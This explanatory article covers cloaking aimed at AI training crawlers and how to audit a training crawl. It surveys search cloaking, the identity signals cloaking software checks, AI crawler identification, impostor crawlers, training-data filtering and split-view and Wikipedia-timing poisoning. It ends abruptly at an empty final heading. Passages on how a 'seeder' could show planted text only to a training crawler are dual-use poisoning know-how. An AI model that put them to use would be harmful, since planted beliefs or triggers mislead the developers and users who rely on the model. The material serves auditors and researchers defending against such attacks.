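# Cloaking aimed at AI training crawlers: how search engines detected it and how to check a training crawl

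## What cloaking is and how AI training crawlers come into it

Cloaking means deceptively serving a web crawler different content from what people get at the same address. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically and in bulk. Search engines use crawlers to build their search indexes, and since the 1990s some site owners have fed those crawlers pages written to rank well while sending human visitors somewhere else. AI companies now run crawlers too, and some of these, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, collect text to train the companies' models.

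### What a web request reveals

When someone clicks a link, the browser sends a request for the page to the server that hosts the site. The server usually replies with a file of HTML (the text of the page, with markup for its layout and links), and the browser then separately requests the images, style sheets and scripts that the file lists. A crawler makes the same first request but often just saves the file and goes on to the next address. Web standards don't require a server to send every visitor the same file. Most large sites generate each page when it is requested, and their software can vary the page based on anything the server knows about the visitor.

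Every ordinary request to a web server includes a user agent, a line of text in which the browser or crawler gives its name. GPTBot's user agent contains the crawler's name, a version number and a link to OpenAI's documentation. Any program can send any user agent, so the line doesn't prove who is visiting. The request also comes from an IP address, the network address to which the server sends its reply, so a visitor can't simply invent one and still receive the page. Organisations hold IP addresses in blocks, and a server with a good list of those blocks can tell Google's real crawler from a program using the same user agent.

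Many requests also include the address of the referring page, where the visitor clicked the link. A request from someone who clicked a search result may therefore include the search engine's address, though browsers can shorten or withhold it. The server can also recognise a returning visitor by IP address or by a cookie, a small piece of data it stored in the browser on an earlier visit.

Whether a visitor runs scripts becomes apparent only after the request. A browser runs the JavaScript in a page, which can load more text, rewrite what is on the screen or send the visitor to another address. A simple crawler runs none of it, so the two can receive identical files and end up with quite different pages. This matters to anyone who later compares what they saw.

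### Cloaking in search

*Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011), a study of search cloaking by computer scientists at the University of California, San Diego, describes an example. On 3 May 2011 the researchers searched Google for "bethenney frankel twitter". Frankel, an American television personality, had just sold her cocktail business, and people were searching for her name. The eighth result looked relevant because its snippet contained the search terms, and Google's preview, a snapshot of the page as its crawler had received it, had text and pictures about her. When the researchers clicked the link on a Windows computer, a chain of redirects took them to a page selling fake anti-virus software.

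They then opened the same link with their user agent changed to that of a search crawler, and the site sent them to its harmless front page. Google had been shown a page about Frankel, people who clicked the link got a scam, and a visitor that claimed to be a crawler but came from an IP address that wasn't Google's got the front page. The researchers concluded that the site was recognising Google by its IP addresses, which they call IP cloaking. They also name the other kinds after the clue the site relies on: user-agent cloaking, referrer cloaking and repeat cloaking. In repeat cloaking the scam appears only on a first visit, so a person who goes back to report it no longer sees it.

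Wang and colleagues describe the history of the term "cloaking" as uncertain but trace it to at least 1999, when it entered the vocabulary of search engine optimisation, the trade of getting pages to rank higher. The text that raised a page's ranking often had little in common with what the client wanted people to read, so firms wrote one version for search engines and another for visitors. Wang and colleagues quote the search journalist Danny Sullivan, who wrote in September 2000 that every major performance-based firm he knew of used cloaking.

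Google's spam policies now define cloaking as presenting different content to users and to search engines with the intent to manipulate rankings and mislead users. Showing different content without that intent does not meet the definition. Google's examples are a site that shows search engines a page about travel destinations but shows people one about discount drugs, and a site that inserts keywords only when the user agent belongs to a search engine. Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. Offending sites may rank lower or be removed from the results.

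The best-known penalty was Google's removal of bmw.de from its index in February 2006. Matt Cutts, then a Google engineer, announced it on his blog in *Ramping up on international webspam*, explaining that the site gave search engines one page while a script immediately sent people's browsers to another. According to DW's *Google Removes BMW's German Web Site From Search Index* (2006), Google objected to references to popular search terms such as "used cars" that visitors would not see, and BMW denied misleading anyone. BMW nevertheless took down the redirecting pages, and Cutts reported in *Recent reinclusions* that the site was back in the index.

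Press coverage at the time, such as The Register's *BMW and Ricoh Germany delisted from Google* (2006), treated the affair as cloaking, which it was in the ordinary sense of the word. On Cutts's account, though, the difference arose when the script ran in the visitor's browser, so the server may well have sent everyone the same file. Someone who compared the files without running the scripts could have missed the difference.

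### Differences that are not cloaking

Sites vary their pages for many honest reasons. A phone gets a narrower layout than a desktop computer, and Wang and colleagues describe serving Safari on an iPad differently from Firefox on Windows as a harmless use of the user agent. A shop may choose prices and language by the visitor's country, which it guesses from the IP address. A news site reorders its front page for a logged-in reader, and on most sites the advertisements change from one visit to the next, whoever visits. In most of these cases, a person in the right place, with the right device or account, could see what the crawler saw.

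That last point is close to Google's test for paywalls. A newspaper may let Google's crawler read a paywalled article even though non-subscribers see less. Google does not count this as cloaking if the crawler sees the same full text as subscribers and the newspaper follows Google's guidance on free samples.

The same policies treat hidden text as a separate offence. Hidden text, such as white letters on a white background or type of size zero, is sent to every visitor but is invisible on the screen. It can serve the same purpose as cloaking, but it has to be detected differently. Comparing two copies of a page fetched under different identities reveals cloaked text, which appears in only one copy, but not hidden text, which appears in both.

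A cloaked page does not prove that the site's owner is dishonest. Google notes that hackers commonly use cloaking to hide a break-in from the owner, who sees nothing wrong when opening the page in a browser. An auditor who finds strange text on a reputable site should consider that it may have been hacked before blaming its owner.

### Three kinds of AI fetching

AI companies fetch web pages for different purposes, and what happens to the text depends on the purpose. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a study of tools that artists and other site owners can use to keep AI crawlers out, distinguishes crawlers that gather training data from those that feed AI search engines and those that help an assistant with a user's question.

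A training crawler collects pages in bulk and saves them. The stored copy is the page as the crawler received it, and a company may use it for training long after the visit. Some companies also rely on other people's crawls. The most important of these comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose crawler, CCBot, gathers a large public archive of the web.

A search index crawler also collects pages in bulk, but they go into a database from which an AI product later retrieves passages and links. OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot does this for ChatGPT. Anthropic has a Claude-SearchBot, which specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* lists separately from ClaudeBot.

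An answer-time fetcher opens a page while an AI product is answering a user's question, as ChatGPT-User does for ChatGPT. Text planted for such a fetcher can distort that one answer, while text planted for a search crawler can distort many answers until the company recrawls the page or drops it. If planted text gets into a model through training, it can affect conversations that have no visible connection with the page, and deleting the page from an index will not remove the text's influence from the model.

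In practice the kinds overlap. OpenAI states that when a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, the company may use the results of a single crawl for both purposes, so a page fetched for search can become training data. Liu and colleagues add that text fetched for a user might enter training if a company trains on its conversation logs, and that outsiders cannot verify what companies claim about their use of search pages. Site owners can refuse Google's AI training by using the name Google-Extended, but Google has no separate crawler by that name and fetches the pages through its ordinary crawling. A site could therefore hardly serve cloaked content to Google for training without also serving it to Google Search, which would fall under the spam policies.

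It is less clear whether showing different text to a crawler like GPTBot counts as cloaking. Google's definition concerns differences between what users and search engines see, so its wording doesn't cover a site that treats Google's crawler exactly like a human visitor and shows special text only to GPTBot. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* reported that a clarification on 15 May 2026 confirmed that Google's existing policies, including the one on cloaking, apply to AI-generated answers in Google Search. But Google displays those answers itself, and a search penalty doesn't affect what another company's crawler saves for training.

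### What robots.txt does

A site owner who wants to keep crawlers out usually starts with robots.txt, a plain text file at a standard place on the site. It lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each may visit. Liu and colleagues give an example that lets Google's crawler visit the whole site, bars GPTBot and ChatGPT-User from all of it, and asks all other crawlers to stay out of one directory.

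A robots.txt file is a request that a crawler's operator can ignore. When Liu and colleagues tested crawlers on their own sites, most of the large AI companies' crawlers complied, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot, but ByteDance's Bytespider did not. OpenAI now warns that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages on a user's behalf, because a person started the request. Liu and colleagues also found that over 10 per cent of popular sites had explicitly barred AI crawlers in the file, and that a small but growing number explicitly invited them.

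A newer scheme covers how companies use pages after crawlers have fetched them. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* announced that the company would honour a shared robots.txt signal that lets a site state one preference about AI training to all participating companies. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* reported that Google and Microsoft had similar plans, that none of the three yet supported the signal, and that it does not control crawling. A crawler may still collect pages from a site that has opted out.

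Blocking GPTBot in robots.txt treats one visitor differently from the rest, but it is not cloaking, because anyone can read the rule. The file is also little help against cloaking, since it tells crawlers which pages they may visit but does not control what the server sends them. A site owner who wanted a crawler to collect special text would have good reason to allow it in robots.txt.

### The question for training data

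Seeding is publishing web text so that future AI models learn a chosen belief, association or behaviour. A seeder might want models to recommend a product, repeat one account of a disputed event, or respond in a particular way to a certain phrase. Much of this can be done on pages that anyone can read, criticise or report. Cloaking would prevent that scrutiny if a seeder could show the chosen text only to training crawlers and an ordinary page to everyone else.

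Someone seeding a training crawl would use the spammer's technique with the roles reversed, sending the special text to the crawler and an ordinary page to people. In the Frankel case, Google's crawler received the bait and people received the scam. The scammer earned nothing until a person arrived, so somebody outside Google eventually had to see the bad page. Wang and colleagues relied on this. Their detection crawler had no Google address, but they expected it to catch IP cloaking because a cloaker must still show different visitors different versions. A seeder needs no human visitor. If the special text goes only to a training crawler's genuine addresses, nobody else receives it, and a suspicious reader who opens the page finds nothing odd. The evidence is in the copy stored by the crawler's operator, which outsiders can seldom inspect unless the crawl is public, as Common Crawl's is.

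Whoever runs or audits a training crawl therefore has to check for cloaking. The first step is to assess the risk by finding out whether sites could have told the crawler from an ordinary visitor and whether text shown only to the crawler could plausibly reach a model. The auditor then does a comparison crawl, fetching some of the same addresses again under another identity and comparing the new copies with the stored ones. Many will differ, mostly for innocent reasons such as a changed advertisement or an updated story, so somebody has to judge which differences look deliberate. For those, the operator has to decide whether to drop the page, check the rest of the site, or ask the owner, who may not know about the cloaking.

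## Finding out whether a site can recognise the crawler

A server can show special text to a training crawler only if it can tell the crawler from other visitors. The best evidence on how cloakers do this comes from the software they buy. In *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues took apart ten black-market cloaking packages to see what each one checked. Most of the team worked at Google, and they wanted to know what a security crawler needs in order to see the same pages as human visitors.

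### What cloaking software checks

The researchers searched underground forums for discussions of cloaking software and obtained the ten most popular packages, which cost between $167 and $13,188. The simplest were WordPress plugins that checked the visitor's user agent. The most elaborate were modified versions of the nginx web server that also checked IP addresses and the order of the visitor's actions. The study lists the signals used by each of the six most capable packages.

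| Signal | Packages using it (of six) | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | 6 | Who runs the visitor, if the address is on a list of known crawlers |
| User agent | 6 | The name the visitor gives |
| Referring page | 6 | Whether the visitor clicked a link in a search engine |
| Reverse DNS | 4 | The host name of the visitor's machine, which may contain the operator's name |
| Location | 4 | The country the address appears to be in |
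| JavaScript | 3 | Whether the visitor runs scripts, as a browser does |
| Search terms | 2 | What the person searched for, if the referring address includes it |
| Time window | 2 | Whether the same address has visited recently |
| Order of actions | 2 | Whether the visitor opened one page and soon clicked through to the next |

The address check needs a list of known crawler addresses. Four of the ten packages came with one, and the others let customers upload their own. Three of the four used the same commercial list, which the seller updated twice a day and sold for $350 a year. It held 54,166 addresses, about 40 per cent of them Bing's, 28 per cent Yahoo's and 10 per cent Google's. Customers' sites could also report every visitor's address and request headers to a central server, which helped the seller spot new crawlers.

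The fourth list was fixed and far larger. It covered about 51.7 million addresses belonging to 122 organisations and individuals, including 30 security companies, 42 hosting providers and 9 search companies. The total is a little misleading, because domain registrars and universities accounted for about 36 million of the addresses. For example, the list's author had blocked MIT's entire huge range. The fixed list and the commercial one shared only two blocks of addresses, both Google's. Invernizzi and colleagues concluded that cloakers used the commercial list to deceive search engines and the fixed one to hide from security companies and researchers.

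When an address wasn't on their lists, four of the ten packages did a reverse DNS lookup, which returns the host name the network's owner has given the address. Google's search crawlers have host names ending in googlebot.com, so the lookup can identify them even at a new address. Some packages then added the address to their lists.

The user-agent check was cruder. The packages searched the user-agent line for fragments such as "google", "bingbot" and "yandex", along with the general words "crawler" and "spider". "Spider" would match ByteDance's Bytespider today, but none of the listed fragments appears in GPTBot's user agent, so this check would miss GPTBot in a 2016 package unless someone had updated it.

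The remaining signals are based on the visitor's behaviour. Two packages treated any IP address that returned within 24 hours as a crawler. One of these and a third package set a cookie that lasted a few minutes and checked for it when the visitor clicked through to the next page. Crawlers usually queue links and open them later, perhaps from another machine, so they arrive without the cookie.

The researchers also looked at cloaked pages in Google's search results and advertisements, where JavaScript was the most common test. They estimated that 22.4 per cent of cloaked search results and 49.6 per cent of cloaked ads used it, while 14.3 and 20.7 per cent checked for Google's address or user agent. They inferred these figures from how their detection system performed when it left out certain kinds of visitor.

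Invernizzi and colleagues noticed that these ten packages relied on much the same few signals, possibly because sellers copied one another, but they don't claim that many cloakers used the packages. The study is ten years old and covers search and advertising, so it is evidence of what cloakers can check rather than of what anyone does to AI crawlers.

### Picking out one crawler

A spammer uses these signals to check that a visitor is a person, and shows the harmless page to anything that doesn't look human enough. A seeder would instead have to identify a particular crawler, because showing the special text to any other visitor risks exposure.

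Behavioural signals are less useful to a seeder than the address, host name and user agent, which can identify one operator. A visitor with no referring page that runs no scripts and never clicks is probably a program, but it could be a search crawler, an archive, a security scanner or a researcher's download tool. A seeder who showed special text to all of them would leave copies with many different operators. An auditor can therefore begin by checking what the crawler reveals through its address, host name and user agent.

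### How AI crawlers identify themselves

Cloakers in 2016 paid for lists of crawler addresses. Several operators of AI crawlers now publish their crawlers' addresses for free so that site owners can check who is visiting.

| Crawler | Names itself | Publishes its addresses | Runs JavaScript | Collects for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
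| CCBot (Common Crawl) | Yes | Yes, with reverse DNS for most | Probably not | Yes, through a public archive that others use |
| Meta-ExternalAgent (Meta) | Yes | Unclear | Probably not | Reportedly, and it also supplies chatbot answers |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Yes | Unclear | Probably not | Reportedly |
| Googlebot (Google) | Yes | Yes, with reverse DNS | Yes | Yes, unless the site refuses through Google-Extended |

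OpenAI publishes GPTBot's full user agent and a file of its IP addresses, so a site can check a visit that claims to be GPTBot by looking for the address in that file. According to TrustMyIP's *gptbot verifier*, a page by a vendor of address-checking tools, the file overlaps with the one for OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler, because the two run on shared machines. If so, a site can't always tell from the address alone whether OpenAI is visiting for training or for search, and also needs the user agent. PPC Land reported that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed the mention of training from its description of OAI-SearchBot, although OpenAI still says that it may use one crawl for both purposes.

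Anthropic describes three robots, one that gathers data for model development, one that searches the web, and one that retrieves pages at users' direction. Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs* (2026) quotes the company's description of ClaudeBot as collecting web content that "could potentially contribute" to training its models. Site owners can also identify crawlers without reading each company's documentation. Cloudflare, whose security service stands between many websites and their visitors, sorts the main AI crawlers by the same three purposes in its *Bot reference*. Pathwren maintains a similar public table, with each crawler's user agent and a link to its address list.

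Common Crawl runs CCBot from dedicated addresses with reverse DNS. The first three IPv4 blocks in the list in Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, dated November 2024, contain only 20 addresses in total. CCBot also has a block of IPv6 addresses, which had no reverse DNS at that date, so a site had to check those against the list. Other organisations train on Common Crawl's archive, so a site that can recognise CCBot may be able to get cloaked pages into the training data of several of them.

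A site can recognise Googlebot by its address or its host name, since Google publishes the address ranges and the pattern of the host names. The host name is not enough by itself, because whoever controls a block of addresses can give them any name. A careful site therefore finds the host name for the address, then looks up that host name and checks that it leads back to the same address.

The evidence on Meta-ExternalAgent and Bytespider is thinner. Both identify themselves by name, and people generally describe them as training crawlers, but it is unclear whether their operators publish complete address lists. A site may be able to recognise them without those lists if they crawl from their operators' own networks, because public registers show which organisation holds each block of addresses.

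The JavaScript column is also uncertain. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026), a study of how sites detect automated visitors, places GPTBot among the simple fetchers, which download a page's HTML and can't run its scripts. That classification is background to the study, which did not test GPTBot. Fayolle and colleagues add that simple fetching is common in large-scale data collection because it needs little computing power, so the other training crawlers probably work this way too. Google, however, opens pages in a version of Chrome after the first fetch. Whoever runs a crawl can find out whether it runs JavaScript by checking the crawler's settings.

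### Google-Extended

Google-Extended is only a robots.txt setting, although many lists of AI crawlers include it. It affects how Google uses a page after fetching it, so the request has Googlebot's user agent and comes from Googlebot's addresses whether or not the site blocks Google-Extended.

A seeder who wanted to reach Google's models by cloaking would therefore have to send the special text to Googlebot and risk a search penalty. People might also see some of the text in a search snippet. A site that sends special text only to GPTBot faces neither risk, so Google's search business gives its training data some protection that other companies' data lacks.

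Refusing training through Google-Extended doesn't make a site suspicious, and allowing it doesn't make a site safe. A seeder would naturally leave it allowed.

### Chatbots that fetch pages under browser names

Operators publish names and addresses only for the crawlers they choose to declare. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested which visitors supplied 22 chatbots with web pages.

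The researchers registered 20 web domains with no recent history and wrote a site for each about an invented person or company. Every site had ten blanks for details such as a home town or a favourite food. When a new visitor arrived, the server filled the blanks with random values, recorded them, and gave that visitor the same values on every later visit. It treated requests with the same user agent from the same network as one visitor. On average, each site had 592 distinct visitors, most of them bots.

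After two months, in March and April 2026, the researchers asked the chatbots about the invented people and companies. If a chatbot repeated details that only one visitor had received, its answer must have drawn on that visitor's copy. A chatbot might produce the right word by chance, so the team ignored matches on a single detail and excluded numbers and ambiguous words.

Eighteen of the 22 chatbots gave usable answers. DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid returned nothing about the sites. Many answers contained details that the server had given to crawlers the companies declare. ChatGPT repeated details served to OAI-SearchBot, Amazon's Nova those served to Amazonbot, and Meta's Llama those served to meta-externalagent. But six chatbots repeated details that the server had given to visitors with ordinary browser names: Baidu's ERNIE, xAI's Grok, Upstage's Solar, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's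 Kimi, and Reka.

Kimi was the most extreme case. Its answers matched copies served to visitors using the names of eight browsers and other desktop programs, and the researchers inferred that its fetcher switched between names, possibly to avoid detection. The test shows which copy reached the chatbot but can't prove who fetched it, and a company that supplies search results to Moonshot AI might have done so.

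Several chatbots also repeated details that only another company's search crawler had received. Grok, Kimi, Perplexity, Qwen, Reka and Step-3 repeated text served to Googlebot. Every such Googlebot visit came from Google's own network, so Seiden and colleagues ruled out other crawlers posing as Googlebot and assumed that the chatbots were using search results. Claude, Mistral's Vibe and Venice repeated text served to the crawler of Brave, a smaller search engine. Text cloaked for Googlebot could therefore appear in a chatbot's answers even if the chatbot's company never crawled the site.

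The study covered only 20 sites and sent its questions from one university network. More importantly, the researchers say that its two-month window probably captured pages fetched for answers rather than for training. The results still show that a site that recognised AI crawlers only by their declared names would have treated the visitors behind some of Grok's and Kimi's answers as people and sent them the same pages. They don't show that any company collects training data under browser names, which is a separate dispute.

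### Visitors posing as AI crawlers

It is also easy to mistake other software for an AI crawler. *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* (Markovic, 2026) reports an investigation by GreyNoise, a security company that monitors internet scanning. Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, GreyNoise saw one piece of software using six crawler names that belonged to four AI companies. Requests under all six names came from the same 824 addresses in almost equal volume. In the previous 90 days, the same software had used more than 1,500 other user agents, most of them belonging to ordinary browsers.

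The visitors asked for files that often contain passwords, private keys and access codes for cloud services, presumably hoping that sites would let a well-known crawler through. GreyNoise compared the 824 addresses with the published ranges of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Amazon and found no matches. GreyNoise could not confirm whether the attackers obtained any files.

The six false crawlers were also recognisable by their behaviour, because none of them requested robots.txt. Anthropic's real crawler requested that file more than any other, at 12 per cent of its traffic. In the same period, thousands of visits under the ClaudeBot name came from Anthropic's published addresses. Common Crawl also warns that other crawlers falsely use the name CCBot.

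A ClaudeBot entry in a server's log doesn't prove that Anthropic visited, because other clients can use that name. An auditor has to check the IP address before concluding that the page could have entered a training crawl. Impostors are also a problem for anyone planting text for the crawler. A site that identified the crawler by user agent alone would also send the planted text to every impostor, and some of them might be researchers.

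### Recognising a visitor that hides its name

A site may still recognise a crawler that sends a browser's user agent. Before a program sends its user agent over an encrypted connection, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. The contents and order of this list depend on the software, so it works as a fingerprint. If the crawler runs the page's scripts, they can also read the screen size, the number of processor cores and many other details.

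Fayolle and colleagues tested how well such fingerprints distinguish one visitor from another. They set up test sites and sent 12 tools to them, including six AI agents that operate a browser for a user. They also visited the sites themselves in Chrome and Firefox. None of the three simple fetching tools produced an encryption fingerprint that matched one from the researchers' own browsing. A server could therefore detect a simple crawler that had only changed its user agent to Chrome's, even before reading that user agent.

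The researchers trained a program to guess which script-running tool, or which kind of human visit, had produced each fingerprint. It was right 59.6 per cent of the time using network addresses, 45.4 per cent using encryption fingerprints, 93.1 per cent using browser details and 99.3 per cent using all three. Some tools had a "stealth" mode that made them easier to spot, because changing one detail produced combinations that ordinary browsers don't have. The 99.3 per cent is probably optimistic, because the human visits all came from two Linux laptops and a real site's visitors are far more varied.

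A visitor's behaviour on a page can also suggest that it is automated. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded seven AI browsing agents and 56 students booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum on a test site. The agents were recognisable because they pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. The team's detector recognised all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one.

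These methods matter more to an auditor planning a disguised crawl than for recognising a declared crawler, which identifies itself anyway. A seeder who wants to stay hidden only has to notice that a visitor isn't the crawler, and will then show it the ordinary page. But a site that sends special text to all automated visitors might detect that the disguised crawl is automated and send it that text too, so the auditor's copy would match the crawler's.

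### Signed requests

Address lists are an awkward way to prove identity. Operators have to keep them up to date and announce when a crawler moves to another network, and crawlers for different purposes may share addresses. Web Bot Auth, an emerging system, uses cryptographic signatures instead. The operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The crawler uses the secret key to sign part of each request, and the site uses the public key to check the signature. Another program can copy the crawler's name but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

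Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria report that bot-detection companies have begun to implement the system, but participation is voluntary and many operators don't identify themselves consistently. Of the six agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested, only ChatGPT Agent identified itself with signature headers. ChatGPT Agent acts for a user, so its signatures don't show that GPTBot signs its requests. OpenAI, Common Crawl and Google tell sites to check their crawlers by IP address or host name. It is unclear how many training crawlers sign their requests.

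Honest site owners have good reasons to want crawlers identified more reliably. Many want to keep AI crawlers out. According to Originality.AI figures cited by PPC Land, 35.7 per cent of the world's top 1,000 sites refused GPTBot in August 2024. Others want to charge for access, and Cloudflare's "pay per crawl" service works only if the site knows whom to bill. Both lose out if impostors can use a crawler's name.

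Better crawler identification also makes a seeder less likely to be caught. If a site checks only the user agent, it will show the planted text to anyone using GPTBot's. If it also checks the IP address, only visitors on OpenAI's machines will receive the text. A signature would be stricter still, since an outsider couldn't imitate the crawler without OpenAI's key. Crawler operators could stop publishing their addresses, but honest site owners would then find it harder to detect impostors, and cloakers can gather addresses for themselves, as the market of 2016 shows.

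An outside auditor who copies only the crawler's user-agent name can catch a site that identifies the crawler by name alone, but a site that also checks IP addresses or signatures will send the auditor the same page as everyone else. The crawler's operator can fetch the page from its own addresses, with its own signature if it uses one, and receive whatever the site sends its crawler.

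## Judging whether a page shown only to a crawler could reach a model

A site that recognises a training crawler controls what the crawler saves, but the saved page may not be used to train a model. AI developers discard most of the text they crawl, and a few surviving pages may have no noticeable effect. To judge the risk, an auditor needs to know what developers discard and how much planted text it takes to alter a model.

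### From the stored copy to the training set

Few AI companies explain in detail how they turn crawled pages into training text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, explains this for Common Crawl, the source of most of the model's text. The developers started with 104 of Common Crawl's archives, containing 252.6 billion documents. They extracted each page's plain text, dropped documents that failed simple rules, then removed duplicates.

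Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested how much planted text would get through steps like these. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. Anyone can read the comments, so this isn't cloaking, but comments and cloaked pages go through the same processing after the crawl. The researchers replaced the real comments on pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl archive with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, then processed the pages with the tools used to prepare Olmo 3's training data.

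Text can reach a model only if it is in the file the crawler saves. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it misses any text they load. Graf and colleagues found that online advertisements disappear this way, leaving only an empty slot in the saved file. A crawler-only page with its text in the file avoids this problem, but the crawler may never find the page if nothing links to it.

Software then extracts the readable text and discards menus, buttons and other clutter. In the test, it kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments. It would probably keep planted text on a crawler-only page more often, since the page's owner can make that text the main article, which the software should keep.

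Filters remove most of the remaining pages. The first set of rules, which covered things like document length, repetition and blocked addresses, kept 28.8 per cent of the pages. A filter for English text kept 40.4 per cent of those, and a program that scores writing quality kept 47.1 per cent of the pages that passed both. Only 5.5 per cent of the pages passed all three. Most would have failed without the planted comments, since only 7.2 per cent passed with their original comments. The filters assess whole pages, and the planted comments made up only a small part of each one.

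A crawler-only page would probably be filtered out if it was very short, repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. A fluent page would have a good chance of getting through, even if everything on it was false. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this from crawler tarpits, which answer AI crawlers with endless generated pages to waste their time. Published filtering methods kept 16.4 per cent of the tarpit text, but 91.9 per cent after a trivial change to its punctuation. The paper concludes that the filters respond to a document's format and don't check whether its content is correct.

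Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates because repeated crawls of one site produce the same text many times and near-copies appear on different sites. Someone who planted identical text on hundreds of pages would lose most of it at this step. Pages that made the same claim in different words would remain, and removing duplicates had no effect on the comments that Graf and colleagues planted. It also would not necessarily remove a cloaked page that the crawler had already collected in its ordinary form, because the two texts differ.

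Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions, but kept about two thirds of the planted claims that favoured one company over another. Rewriting would therefore be a weak defence against someone who planted text to spread an opinion.

Finally, developers choose how much of each kind of text to use, so a page that passes every filter may still be left out of the training data, or may be included more than once. *Olmo 3* describes aiming for a dataset with little repetition, with most of that repetition in high-quality text, so a page with a high quality score might be more likely to be repeated.

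Combining the stages, Graf and colleagues estimated that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl's pages could carry a planted comment into the training set. That is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Olmo 3's data, at 0.067 per cent. The estimate is low mainly because only 3.4 per cent of the 181,857 pages they scanned had comments. A site's owner doesn't need a comment section, and without that limit the same figures suggest that about 4 per cent of crawler-only pages would survive. A page written as a proper article might survive more often. These estimates rely on one published set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

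None of these steps involves fetching the page again as an ordinary visitor. Once a cloaked page is in the archive, its chances of reaching a model depend on how it is written and how many copies there are, as they do for an uncloaked page.

### Pages that change over time

A site can also deceive the people who build a training set without telling one visitor from another. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe two ways to do this. Poisoning means tampering with a model's training data so that the model misbehaves. Many earlier studies had assumed that an attacker could tamper with the data, but Carlini and colleagues examined whether an outsider could get poisoned data into real datasets.

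The first attack is called split-view poisoning. Large image datasets usually consist of a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and users download the images from the original sites, perhaps years later. By then, some site owners have let their domain names lapse. Anyone can buy a lapsed name and put a different image at the old address, so users can get a different image from the one the dataset's compilers saw.

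In 2022 the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets and noted which had lapsed and were for sale. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough of them to control at least 0.01 per cent of the images in any of the ten datasets for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, a set of 408 million captioned images, that is about 40,000 images. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in six of the datasets.

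| Dataset | Released | Images at lapsed domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | At least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |

Older lists are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new lists are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, 0.1 per cent of its images were already at lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

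To find out whether anyone still downloaded these images, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They returned only error messages, but counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. About 77 per cent of the traffic had the same user agent, a string for a 2020 version of Firefox that a popular download tool sends with every request. A hostile owner could have used that user agent to pick out dataset downloads and show everyone else something harmless, combining split-view poisoning with cloaking.

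The researchers also simulated the damage by training an image-recognition model on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten targets, they swapped in 1,000 altered images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. For 60 per cent of the targets, the model then gave an unrelated picture the wrong label they had chosen. In another test, a filter for sexual content flagged about 90 per cent of the harmless pictures they had selected. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack on LAION-400M or Conceptual Captions, another dataset, and found none.

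The second attack depends on timing. Developers who train on Wikipedia use the full copies it publishes at regular intervals. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but an edit that is live when its article is copied stays in that copy permanently. The researchers could predict, usually to within about half an hour, when an article would be copied. From past editing records, they estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ran from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expected Wikipedia's editing limits and blocks to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

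Both attacks change the page for everyone who visits at a given moment, so people can see the altered picture or vandalised article, and an older copy reveals the change. Cloaking shows different versions to different visitors at the same time, so a person who opens the page during the crawl still sees nothing wrong. The checksums that Carlini and colleagues proposed (short codes computed from a file's contents) would reveal a file that had changed since the compilers listed it, but a checksum computed from a cloaked copy would match that copy.

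Carlini and colleagues also described a version of the attack for Common Crawl, though they didn't try it. An attacker could buy a lapsed domain that Common Crawl had visited before and wait for the crawler to return. No volunteers check Common Crawl's archive for vandalism, so the attacker's text would stay there. The attack would work without cloaking, but cloaking would hide the text from people who visited the site.

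### How many documents it takes

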